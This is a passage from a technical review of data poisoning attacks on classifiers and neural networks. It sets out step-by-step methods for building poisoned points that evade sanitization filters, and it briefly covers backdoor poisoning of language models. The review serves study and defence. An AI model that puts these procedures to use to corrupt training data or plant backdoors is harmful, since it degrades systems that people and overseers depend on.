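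In the first experiments, the filter used the true class means, which no real defender knows. One data set, MNIST-1-7, had 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7. Another, Dogfish, had 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, described by 2,048 features from a neural network. Even when the attacker added poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the error above 4% on either set. The bounds were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. 2012-style gradient ascent did worse than the new attack and seemed to get stuck in local optima.

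A real defender has to estimate the class means from data that may already be poisoned. In that setting, 30% poison raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The attacker puts nearly all the poisoned points in one place, which pulls the estimated mean of their class towards them. This rotates the slab so that it lets through points far on the wrong side.

The effect depends heavily on the amount of poison. If two classes are equally large and all the poison carries the label of one of them, poison equal to 30% of the clean data makes up 37.5% of that class and moves its estimated mean 37.5% of the way to the poisoned points. At 3%, the mean moves less than 6% of the way. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both image sets were resilient to up to 5% poison.

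### Building points that pass five filters

A year later the same three researchers took the attacker's side. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, limited the poison to 3% of the clean data and tested each attack against five filters:

- the sphere rule;
- the slab rule;
- a loss filter, which trains a model on all the data and removes the points it fits worst;
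- a filter that removes points far from the few directions in which the data vary most, similar to the PCA detector for backbone networks;
- a nearest-neighbour filter, which removes points whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away.

Every filter removed 5% of the points in each class. An attack's score was the damage it did under the filter most effective against it.

The attacker gets past the last three filters by placing his points close together. A group of six or more nearly identical points passes the nearest-neighbour test wherever it lies. The model also tends to fit a tight group more closely, which lowers the loss on those points.

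An attacker can concentrate the poison in a few distinct points without weakening the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that against an SVM or logistic regression, with a convex set of permitted points, two distinct points, one per class, can do whatever a larger collection can. In an SVM, a poisoned point that falls short of the margin contributes −yx to the gradient of the training loss. Ten such points with the same label therefore contribute as much as ten copies of their average, which is also permitted because the set is convex. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can make the copies differ by adding a little random noise.

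The sphere and slab rules are harder to defeat with so little poison, so the attacker has to treat them as constraints. The influence attack, the first of the new attacks, is the gradient ascent of 2012 with two changes. It moves only two points, and after each step it returns each point to the nearest position that both rules allow. It is slow because it still has to predict the effect of retraining at every step.

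Koh and colleagues avoided this with their KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a general form of the optimality conditions used in 2012. In the regression example from the previous section, an added point (x, y) leads to a slope w that satisfies

w(10 + x²) = 10 + xy

In the KKT attack, the attacker first chooses the slope w he wants the model to learn, then solves for the poison point x without gradient ascent. For a slope of 0.5 and a poison label of −1, the equation becomes 0.5x² + x − 5 = 0, which gives x ≈ 2.32.

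Against an SVM, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker trains an SVM on the clean data and selects test examples that it fits badly.
2. He flips their labels, adds several copies of them to the clean data, and trains again. The result is a decoy, a model with a high test error that still fits the clean training data fairly well.
3. He computes G, the slope of the regularised training loss on the clean data at the decoy. It is not zero, because the decoy is not the best model for the clean data.
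4. He looks for a positive point x₊ and a negative point x₋ that cancel this slope, by minimising ‖G − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋‖². Here ε₊ and ε₋ are the amounts of poison in the two classes. Both points must satisfy the sphere and slab rules and have a low loss under the decoy, so that the loss filter keeps them too.
5. He repeats this for seven ways of dividing the poison between the classes and for many decoys, and keeps the attack that causes the highest test error.

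With the division fixed, the fourth step is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. (The paper is inconsistent about the first step. Its algorithm selects examples by their loss before the flip, but its description of the experiments uses the loss afterwards.) When the features are word counts, the attacker rounds at random, so 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 30% and 0 otherwise. He uses each rounded point two or three times to keep the points bunched.

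These are the test errors with 3% of poison, again for the filter that worked best:

| Data set | No attack | Influence attack | KKT attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron e-mails (spam or not) | 3% | 18.3% | 22.5% |
| IMDB film reviews (positive or negative) | 12% | too slow to run | 27.8% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% | not tested |
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | little change | not tested |

On the e-mails, the influence attack raised the error by a few more points when the attacker kept updating his estimate of the filters. The older gradient attack, which made the same correction after each step but lacked the bunching and careful rounding, never raised the error above 10%. The KKT attack reached an error of 17% in 27 seconds on two processor cores, whereas the influence attack took 286 minutes with a graphics card.

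The e-mail figures probably overstate the damage to new messages. Koh and colleagues let the attacker see the test set, and the KKT attacker uses it both to build decoys and to choose among the finished attacks. The e-mail test set has only 1,035 messages but more than 5,000 features, so some of the errors may be specific to those messages. The IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews, so this is less of a concern there. A human reader might also notice poisoned texts, because the method doesn't make the words form sentences.

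Koh and colleagues also differ from Demontis and colleagues on regularisation. They found that increasing it can make a filtered SVM more vulnerable, because the SVM becomes less able to fit the few poisoned points. A flexible model can fit such points with a small adjustment, after which they no longer affect it. Under very strong regularisation, every training point falls short of the margin and the weights are proportional to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the poisoned points count in full. The two results are compatible, since Demontis and colleagues studied gradient attacks on undefended learners and Koh and colleagues studied attacks built to pass a filter, but they leave the old advice without general support.

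### A heuristic that rivals gradient ascent

The KKT attack still needs the victim's training data and an optimality condition. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether attacking a linear classifier requires either. Their method, BetaPoisoning, places points labelled as one class where the other class is densest.

To poison a classifier of 4s and 0s, for example, the attacker takes a few random images of 4s from his own data and adds them together with random weights. He estimates how typical the resulting image x is of 4s by

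P(x) = average of exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/h) over his images xᵢ of 4s

where h is the average distance between two of those images. He then adjusts the weights by gradient ascent until P hardly changes any more, and labels the result as 0. The search covers one weight per chosen image instead of 784 pixels, and he never trains a model.

In a plane with two separate clouds of points, Cinà and colleagues found that the validation loss would be highest if the poisoned point lay in a far corner. BetaPoisoning puts the point in the middle of a cloud and still works. The slope of the hinge loss may explain why. A mislabelled point at the centre of a class pulls the weights in the opposite direction to an average correctly labelled example. It keeps pulling for as long as the model classifies it by its features rather than its label, whereas correctly labelled examples beyond the margin exert no pull.

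The researchers compared BetaPoisoning with random label flips, the 2012 attack on SVMs, and the attack on logistic regression by Demontis and colleagues. They trained the victim models on 400 images of two digits, or on 300 photographs of ships and frogs or ships and horses. BetaPoisoning took far less computing time than the gradient attacks and did about as much damage, or more when the victim was weakly regularised. For logistic regression, its speed advantage grew with the number of features. It also worked on classifiers of three digits, which the 2012 attack was not designed for.

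This comparison is too narrow to show that bilevel optimization is unnecessary for linear classifiers. The gradient attacks solve the bilevel problem only approximately and often stop at local maxima, so an attack that matches them may still fall short of the optimum. The comparison also leaves out the KKT attack, which had already cut the computing time from hours to seconds.

A more serious limitation is that the heuristic does not account for filters, and the comparison used undefended classifiers. A point at the centre of the wrong class is as far from the mean of its labelled class as the two class means are from each other. The slab rule measures this distance, so it would remove the point if the classes are well separated but might keep it if they overlap.

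### Why some data sets resist

The same filters that protected MNIST-1-7 did little for film reviews. Steinhardt and colleagues had already seen this with the filter that knows the true class means:

| | MNIST-1-7 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 13,007 | 25,000 |
| Features | 784 | 89,527 |
| Error without attack | about 1% | 12% |
| Poison added, relative to the clean data | 30% | 3% |
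| Highest error under the attacks tried | at most 4% | 23% |

The attack added 11 percentage points to the error on the IMDB reviews and at most about 3 on the digits, although the ratio of poison to clean data was ten times higher for the digits. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words among IMDB's features. Each such word gives the attacker another direction in which to move a point without the filter removing it, but doesn't help separate good reviews from bad ones.

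A model's resistance also depends on how far the attacker wants to move it. In the regression example, one point with the label −1 can lower the slope from 1 to 0.5. Lowering it to 0 takes four such points if x must stay between −3 and 3. For a slope of −0.5, the optimality condition requires the sum of x − 0.5x² over all added points to be 15. Each point contributes at most 0.5, so the attacker needs at least 30.

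*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) proves a lower bound of this kind on the number of points an attacker needs to reach a given model, and presents an attack that adds points one at a time. If the loss is convex and the victim uses suitable regularisation, the victim's model converges to the attacker's chosen model as the number of points grows. For the same number of points, the attack came closer to every chosen model than the KKT attack did. When the goal was a high overall error, the two did about equally well, because the attacker still has to guess which model to aim for.

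The most general explanation comes from Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*. They noticed that linear learners on some data sets withstand the best known attacks without any defence. For normally distributed classes, they worked out how an optimal attack behaves and proved that a linear learner can be robust if the classes are far apart, each class has low variance, and the region in which the attacker may place points is small.

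A simple calculation shows how much the first two conditions matter. Suppose that both classes have a standard deviation of 1 along a line and that poisoning shifts the boundary by 1 from the midpoint between them. The total error then changes as follows:

- With means 6 apart, it rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.
- With means 2 apart, it rises from 16% to 26%.
- With means 6 apart but a standard deviation of 2, it rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

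The size of the permitted region determines how far a given number of points can shift the boundary, and it is the only one of the three factors that a filter can change directly. This explains why a filter works so well on MNIST-1-7, where the classes are already far apart, and less well on IMDB.

Suya and colleagues think their results largely explain why the same attacks succeed on some standard data sets and fail on others. But their proof covers only normal distributions, which word counts do not follow. The certified bounds of 2017 also help little with text, because they are far above the damage the attacks achieved. A defender with text data knows that the known attacks can roughly double the error on film reviews with 3% poison, but not how much worse an unknown attack could be.

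## A few heavily altered points against neural networks

The attacks on linear models rely on an equation that describes the solution to the training problem, but neural networks rarely satisfy such an equation. A neural network passes its input through several layers, each of which multiplies the previous layer's numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. In a convolutional network, a common type for images, some layers apply the same small set of weights at every position. Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A 2017 attack had almost no effect on a convolutional network. By 2023, researchers could lower the accuracy of much larger networks by several percentage points with 3% poison.

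### Why the 2012 gradient does not scale

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) used implicit differentiation to predict the result of retraining, which for a general model gives dθ/dx = −H⁻¹B. H contains the second derivatives of the training loss, so for a model with p parameters it has p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. For that network, H would have about 200 billion entries and take up some 800 gigabytes.

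An attacker can avoid building H. To multiply it by a vector z, he computes the gradient of the training loss at the weights w and at w + hz for a small h, subtracts the first from the second and divides by h. Conjugate gradient, a standard method for solving linear equations, needs only such products. But the formula also assumes that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, and people usually stop training a network before that.

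Even at such a point, H may have no inverse. For example, the network f(x) = uvx has one weight in each of two layers. If it is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1 with the loss ½(uv − 1)², every pair of weights with uv = 1 fits perfectly. At u = v = 1, all four entries of H are 1, so H has no inverse. Which pair training finds depends on the initial weights, so the training data alone do not determine the network that the attacker is trying to influence.

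### Running training backwards

Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the optimality condition with the training procedure itself. If the victim takes T steps of gradient descent with step size η, the final weights are a long but explicit function of the poisoned point. The attacker can differentiate it by the chain rule, starting from the last step. The obvious way to do this requires storing the weights after every step, which takes too much memory for a large network. Back-gradient optimization, a technique that others had developed for tuning the settings of learning algorithms, recovers the earlier weights by undoing the steps one at a time:

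1. Train for T steps and keep only the final weights w.
2. Compute a, the gradient of the validation loss with respect to w, and set d, the slope for the poisoned point, to zero.
3. Subtract ηaB from d, where B again measures how the training gradient changes when the point moves.
4. Subtract ηaH from a, using the shortcut for products with H.
5. Add η times the training gradient to w, which undoes one training step.
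6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until all T steps are undone. The attacker then moves the point along d and starts again.

This takes time proportional to T, and its memory use does not grow with T. Training also does not have to finish. In the regression example used for the 2012 attack, a poisoned point at x = 3 with label −1 gives the training gradient 19w − 7, and implicit differentiation gives a slope of −0.169. If training starts from w = 0 with η = 0.02, differentiating through 5 steps gives a slope of −0.121, 10 steps gives −0.162, and 20 steps gives −0.169.

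These figures use the true intermediate weights. The published algorithm recovers them only approximately, because it undoes each step using the gradient at the weights after the step, not before it. In the example, the first training step moves w from 0 to 0.14, and undoing it gives 0.053 instead of 0. Smaller steps reduce this error.

The method worked on small models. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained two linear classifiers and a network with one hidden layer of ten units on 100 e-mails, plus up to 20 poisoned ones. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error rose to as much as 30% for the linear classifiers and 25% for the network. On a collection of ransomware and harmless programs, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

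They tested the convolutional network on images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, with 1,000 training images and 10 poisoned ones. The error rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Ten poisoned images computed for a logistic regression model raised that model's error from 2% to 4.3% but had no effect on the convolutional network.

The paper nevertheless concludes that an attacker with a small fraction of the training points can significantly compromise neural networks. That holds for the ten-unit network but not for the convolutional one. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that deep networks (those with many layers) seem more resilient and need a fuller study. Their experiment on the convolutional network could not show whether the network was robust or the attack had failed to find harmful points. The attack optimized its points one at a time, and its ten points made up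 less than 1% of the training set.

### Poisoning as a game between attacker and learner

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison on full-sized data sets. They described poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. The attacker leads by choosing the poison, and the learner follows by training on it. This is mathematically still the bilevel problem of 2012, but the new name draws attention to the order of play. When the learner moved first, the attack reduced a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.47 percentage points, compared with 1.11 when the attacker did.

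Their attack, called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), never waits for training to finish. The attacker takes one step, the learner takes 20 ordinary training steps on the clean and poisoned data, and the two continue to alternate. The attacker's step follows the slope

−vᵀH⁻¹B

where v is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights. This is the 2012 formula, evaluated at the learner's current weights and computed with conjugate gradient. It is a second-order update because H and B contain second derivatives. A first-order update would not move the poison, since the validation loss depends on the poison only through the weights. The learner's replies matter too: when it took no steps, the attack did practically no damage.

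The attacker also trains a second network to turn a clean image and its label into a poisoned image with the same label, instead of optimizing each image separately. Each update to this network changes all the poisoned images at once, so the running time does not depend on how many there are. He first trains it to reproduce its input, which keeps the poisoned images similar to real ones. Without this step, the attack reduced the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.41 points instead of 1.11.

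In the main tests, the poison amounted to 3% of the clean training data, or 1,260 images for the MNIST digits. Lu and colleagues then retrained each victim from scratch and measured its accuracy on all ten digits:

| Training data | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.35% | 98.04% | 99.13% |
| With label flips | 90.83% | 97.99% | 99.12% |
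| With min-max poison | 89.80% | 98.07% | 99.55% |
| With improved min-max poison | 89.56% | 97.82% | 99.05% |
| With back-gradient poison | 89.82% | 97.67% | 99.02% |
| With TGDA poison | 89.56% | 96.54% | 98.02% |

The min-max attack, which Steinhardt and colleagues designed for linear models, looks for points that maximise the loss on the combined training data. A network can have a high loss on the poison and still classify clean images well, and here the min-max poison even raised the convolutional network's accuracy. Koh and colleagues' improved version adds a decoy model built from flipped labels, which hardly affect networks. Even when Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, the two networks each lost only about 0.1 points of accuracy.

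TGDA was also faster than the back-gradient attack. Against the convolutional network, TGDA took 75 hours and the back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, TGDA reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a network with 18 layers, from 94.95% to 89.41%. MetaPoison, a targeted attack that the researchers adapted for comparison, reduced it to 92.90%.

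Although the loss was only one or two points of accuracy, the convolutional network made more than twice as many mistakes as before, and so did ResNet-18. Still, on MNIST every model lost fewer points of accuracy than the percentage of poison added. Lu and colleagues regard this as a limitation and would like a small share of poison to cause a much larger loss.

They also found that earlier attacks had looked stronger partly because the training sets were small. They attacked classifiers of the digits 1 and 7 with the 2012 method and with back-gradient optimization, keeping the poison at 3% and varying the size of the training set. Both attacks became weaker as the training set grew. Many of the most striking results against linear models came from training sets of a hundred to a few hundred examples.

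The attacker does not need to know exactly which model the victim uses. Poison computed for the convolutional network lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by 1.47 points and logistic regression's by 3.22 points. Poison computed for logistic regression itself lowered its accuracy by only 2.79 points, so that attack was not optimal. Poison computed for the simpler models did much less harm to the convolutional network. These tests varied only the model, and the attacker still had the victim's training data.

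### Choosing the damaged model first

The small drops in accuracy could still have been due to weak attacks or to a limit on what a few poisoned points can do to a network. To find out which, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, first considered an attacker who can overwrite the weights directly. Changing the convolutional network's weights by half their overall size lowered its accuracy by about 25 percentage points. TGDA had changed them by 74% and lowered accuracy by only 1.11 percentage points. Much more damaging weights therefore existed within the same distance, but the poison had not led training to them.

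Their gradient canceling attack uses such damaged weights as the target of a refined KKT attack, which also works for losses other than those of linear models. As in the version by Koh and colleagues, the attacker looks for poisoned points whose gradients cancel that of the clean data:

g(clean) + ε·g(poison) = 0

Each g is an average gradient at the target weights, and ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. The attacker uses gradient descent to change the poisoned images, but not their labels, so that the left side gets as close to zero as possible.

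A zero gradient at the target weights does not guarantee that a network trained from scratch will reach them, because training may stop at other weights where the gradient is also zero. Lu and colleagues therefore measured the damage after retraining.

### The share needed to reach a target

Some targets are out of reach for a small amount of poison, even if the poisoned points can have any features. For logistic regression, the reason is a ceiling on how hard one point can pull. Let t be a point's score, counted as positive if it is on the side of its label. The point pulls the weights w away from zero with a strength of

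t / (1 + eᵗ)

This is never more than about 0.278, a value it reaches at t ≈ 1.28. With a higher score, the model already fits the point so well that the pull weakens. If the clean data pull the target weights back towards zero with an average strength R = w·g(clean), the attacker can reach the target only if

ε ≥ R / 0.278

Lu and colleagues illustrate this with three clean points. The points at −1 and 1 are positive and the one at 0 is negative. Logistic regression fits a slope of 0 and a constant of ln 2, or 0.69, which gives every input a two-thirds probability of being positive. An attacker might want to double the constant to 1.39, which raises that probability to four fifths. At that target, the average gradient for the constant is 0.133, so R = 0.133 × 1.39 = 0.185. The threshold is 0.185/0.278, or about 0.66, which means two poisoned points for three clean ones. Adding two positive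 points at 0 reaches the target because four of the five points are then positive, while adding a single point cannot reach it, wherever that point is placed.

The squared loss has no such limit, because a point's influence on the fit grows with its error. In the earlier regression example, adding one point at x = 1 with the label −10 lowers the slope from 1 to 0. In least-squares regression, an attacker who can choose extreme enough values can reach any target, however small the share of poison.

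The threshold applies to exact weights, not to a level of damage. In the three-point example, doubling the constant doesn't change any prediction. More generally, halving all the weights of a two-class linear model makes it less confident and lowers the threshold, but the model still makes the same mistakes. When Lu and colleagues halved the target's weights, with 3% poison, the damage rose from 23 to 44 points for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 12.0 points for the convolutional network. The threshold falls towards zero as the target's weights shrink, but the poisoned features must become more and more extreme.

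On an artificial data set with two features, the theory predicted the outcome well. Poison raised the classifier's error from 0% to 100%, but only when the amount of poison reached the threshold. For networks, reaching the threshold is necessary but not sufficient. The paper's reported thresholds for networks also use the formula for two classes, which predicted the results better than the proven formula. With ten classes, the proven formula gives a threshold about a quarter as high.

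### What gradient canceling achieved

The next table gives the accuracy lost in percentage points. Amounts of poison are relative to the clean data, so 100% means one poisoned image for every clean one. TinyImageNet is a larger collection of photographs, and ResNet-34 is a network with 34 layers.

| Victim | TGDA, 3% | Gradient canceling, 3% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
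| Three-layer network, MNIST | 1.50 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

The earlier attacks were therefore weak largely because of their own limitations. The thresholds also matter less in practice, because an attack can do most of its damage well below them. The convolutional network's target had a threshold of 0.98, almost one poisoned image per clean one, but a tenth of that amount caused about four fifths of the damage.

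These results overstate the attack's strength, because the poisoned images contained pixel values outside the range of the clean data. When Lu and colleagues clipped the MNIST poison to that range, the damage at 3% fell to 11.28 points for logistic regression, 3.25 for the three-layer network and 5.87 for the convolutional one. Ordinary image file formats would enforce such a range automatically, so the clipped figures are more realistic. The clipped attack still did two to five times as much damage as TGDA.

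Two defences reduced the damage further. One of them, Sever, computes the gradient of each training point, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and removes the points that stand out in that direction. For the convolutional network, it cut the damage done by clipped poison to 4.36 points. Sever had also been the most effective filter tried against TGDA, though it recovered only 0.13 points.

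Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into many parts, trains a classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote, so that each poisoned point can influence only one vote. With 1,200 parts and 0.8% unclipped poison, it reduced the accuracy that the convolutional network lost to the attack from 2.77 to 1.66 points. But splitting the data lowered accuracy on clean data from 99.13% to 95.53%, a larger drop than the attack caused without the defence. The trade-off was better for logistic regression, where the defence lowered accuracy on clean data by about one point and recovered 3.6 points lost to the attack.

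A defender who discovers the poison only after training can delete it and retrain. Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen training points without retraining from scratch, which is attractive for large networks. Both approaches require the defender to identify the poison first, but TGDA's poisoned images for the two networks look much like clean ones and keep their original labels.

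### Can an attacker do this in practice?

In their survey, Cinà and colleagues considered it unclear whether an attacker could subvert deep networks in this way in practice. The experiments of 2022 and 2023 partly answer the question by showing that a few per cent of poison can double the error of an 18-layer network trained on tens of thousands of images, and that a stronger attack can nearly quadruple it. But none of these attacks made a deep network useless with that little poison.

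It is still reasonable to doubt that these attacks are practical. The attacker in these tests has the clean training data, usually knows the network's design, and contributes about a thousand images that nobody inspects. An attacker without the training data could use similar data instead. This worked well against linear models, but neither of the two papers tested it on networks.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that a network with many parameters can memorise poisoned examples without performing much worse on clean ones. They list this as a danger because it lets an attacker hide malicious behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. But the same ability may help deep networks resist general degradation, where the attacker wants errors on ordinary inputs.

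Many users no longer train a whole network. In the fine-tuning setup that Cinà and colleagues describe, the user downloads a pretrained network, keeps most of it as a fixed feature extractor, and trains only a final classifier on their own data. If that classifier is linear, the attacker's inner problem is convex again, and the thresholds of Lu and colleagues apply to the extracted features. These users often have few labelled examples, and small training sets are easier to poison, so they may be more exposed than someone who trains a network from scratch. However, the attacker has to find an actual image that produces the desired features.

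### Language models

Large language models train first on huge collections of text, then on examples of a particular task, and then on people's preferences among answers. Zhao and colleagues note that every stage gives attackers an opportunity and that there is still little systematic research on these models' vulnerability.

The best-known results concern backdoors rather than general degradation. In 2025, researchers reported that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, regardless of the size of the model or its training set. There is little reason to expect the same of indiscriminate poisoning. A backdoor trains the model to respond to a pattern that rarely occurs in ordinary text, so almost no clean data counteract it. Poison meant to make the model worse at ordinary text has to outweigh the combined gradient of the clean data, which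 grows with the number of clean examples. The thresholds for classifiers are therefore shares of the training data rather than fixed numbers of points.

The closest thing to a real case is much older and involved no optimization. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn from conversations with users, and in 2016 Tay learned to make offensive statements. Cinà and colleagues count this as poisoning in practice. It resembles an availability violation, since the offensive statements made Tay unusable for its ordinary purpose. But Tay's users supplied much of its training data, whereas someone who publishes poisoned web pages controls only a tiny share of a large language model's training data.

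## Slight changes to every training point

The attacks on neural networks described so far poisoned a small part of the training data, and the clean majority limited the damage. In the all-points setting, the attacker alters all or nearly all training points, each by a small bounded amount, and usually leaves the labels unchanged. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, noise that people can hardly see has lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from about 95% to 6%, which is worse than guessing among the ten classes. The strongest attack in which heavily altered images made up 3% of the training data lowered accuracy by only 14 percentage points.

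The usual bound ε for images is 8/255. An image file stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 such values. The attacker replaces the image xᵢ with xᵢ + δᵢ, where every entry of the noise δᵢ lies between −ε and ε.

In their survey, Cinà and colleagues trace this setting to a 2015 paper. They write that the attacker in that paper controls a large share of the training data but changes each point only slightly. They are right about the large share.

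### An attacker who pays for every change

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, present a bilevel framework for attacks on training data. They count the label-flip paper by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert among earlier work that relied on heuristics and lacked a unifying framework, although it had stated a bilevel problem three years before. Their attacker chooses the altered data D to minimise

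R(θ_D) + E(D, D₀)

D₀ is the original data and θ_D the model that the victim gets by training on D. R measures how far this model is from the one the attacker wants, and E is the effort of making the changes. Against an SVM, the sum is

½‖w − w*‖² + (λ/2)‖X − X₀‖²

where w* holds the weights the attacker wants, X₀ and X are the tables of features before and after the attack, and λ is the price of a change. As in the 2012 attack on SVMs, the attacker replaces the victim's training with its optimality conditions and follows the gradient, but he moves all the points at once instead of one at a time.

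One experiment used 1,600 wines with 11 measurements each, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. An SVM learned to tell better wines from worse ones, and the attacker wanted alcohol content to look like the only thing that mattered. The attacker reached the target weights with an effort of 370, while a simpler method needed 515. With λ = 0.1, an effort of 370 means ‖X − X₀‖² is 7,400, or about 4.6 per wine, so a typical wine moved by more than two standard deviations, mostly in alcohol content.

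In another experiment, the best attack depends on how effort is measured. The data are the number of days of ice on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin for each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 numbers falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend by changing the numbers until the line is flat, with as little effort as possible. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the attacker shifts each year's number in proportion to the year's distance from 1950, by at most five days. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker leaves 100 numbers alone and adds about 170 days of ice to the last one.

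Only the version with squared changes fits the survey's description of slight manipulation, and even there the attacker alters the quantity to be predicted, so the attack is not clean-label. In the wine attack, larger changes incur a larger penalty, but no change is forbidden. Mei and Zhu call the changes to the alcohol values drastic and think that analysts who knew where to look could notice them. Their attacker also aims for particular weights rather than a high error rate. They showed how to optimise an entire training set at once, but a strict limit on each change came later, with the attacks on neural networks.

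### Generating noise for neural networks

A single formula, with variations, covers the main methods:

max over δ of Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y), summed over clean data

subject to θ = argmin over θ of Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

with every entry of δᵢ between −ε and ε

This is the bilevel problem again, except that the noise now covers the victim's whole training set.

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, keep both levels. As in the later TGDA attack, a second network, the generator, produces the noise for each image. The generator's last layer multiplies a number between −1 and 1 by ε, so the noise always respects the bound. When they updated the generator and a stand-in for the victim's network in turns, neither settled down. They therefore worked in rounds:

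1. Start a stand-in network from random weights, train it on images with the current noise, and record its weights at every step.
2. Go back through the recorded weights. At each of them, work out where one training step on the noisy images would lead, and adjust the generator so that the network after that step has a higher loss on clean images.
3. Begin the next round with a new stand-in network.

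After 500 rounds, the noise lowered the accuracy of a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 77.28% to 28.77%, with a bound of 0.032, or just over 8/255. On the MNIST digits, accuracy fell from 99.32% to 0.25%, but with a bound of 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. Most of the damage on MNIST appeared only once the bound exceeded 0.15.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, reverse the attacker's objective. Their noise makes the training loss as low as possible:

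min over δ of min over θ of Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

The idea is that a network learns almost nothing from an image if its loss on that image is already close to zero, because the gradient is then tiny. The algorithm trains a source network for a few steps, then adjusts the noise on each image by moving every colour value a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. If a value ends up further from the original than a set limit allows, the algorithm moves it back to that limit. It alternates between training the network and adjusting the noise until the source network makes hardly any mistakes on the noisy images.

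Huang and colleagues call this a bilevel problem, but both levels minimise the same loss, so it is a single minimisation over the noise and the weights together. A large network can reach almost zero loss on clean training images, so the objective alone does not require any noise. The harm comes from the order of the steps. The noise is updated while the source network is still poorly trained, so it has to supply class information that the network has not yet learned to extract from the images. This is presumably why the method works only if the network takes few training steps between updates of the noise.

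The noise can differ for every image or be the same for all images of a class. The accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.77% to 19.93% with separate noise and from 94.95% to 16.42% with shared noise. Separate noise computed with ResNet-18 also worked when the victim trained a different network, reducing accuracy to 18.89% for a 50-layer ResNet and 29% for VGG-11, an older design.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, drop the inner problem. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a finished model misclassifies it, which makes it a tool for evasion. They train one network on clean data, keep its weights θ* fixed, and solve

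max over δ of Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ*(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

with 250 small steps for each image. The images keep their correct labels and become the victim's training set. In a second version, the attacker assigns each class a wrong one and pushes all its images towards that, for example all dogs towards "cat". The two versions lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 94.56% to 6.25% and 7.25%. With half the usual bound, the second version was clearly stronger, at 23.79% against 40.14%. It was also far stronger on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, where accuracy fell from 66.56% to 1.45%, compared with 36.63% for the first version.

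Huang and colleagues had also tried adversarial noise and found that networks learned well despite it, unless all images of a class shared the same noise. They took only 20 steps to compute the noise for each image. Fowl and colleagues took more than ten times as many and also simulated the random alterations that victims apply to images during training. These two changes may explain the different results.

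| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Bilevel problem? | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a trained generator | Yes, solved approximately | 77.28% | 28.77% |
| Error-minimizing, separate for each image | In name only | 94.77% | 19.93% |
| Error-minimizing, shared within a class | In name only | 94.95% | 16.42% |
| Adversarial examples | No | 94.56% | 6.25% |

The result in the first row comes from a smaller network. Fowl and colleagues tested the generator's noise on ResNet-18 and measured 31.10% accuracy. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only to 90.52%, so the noise's pattern matters much more than its size.

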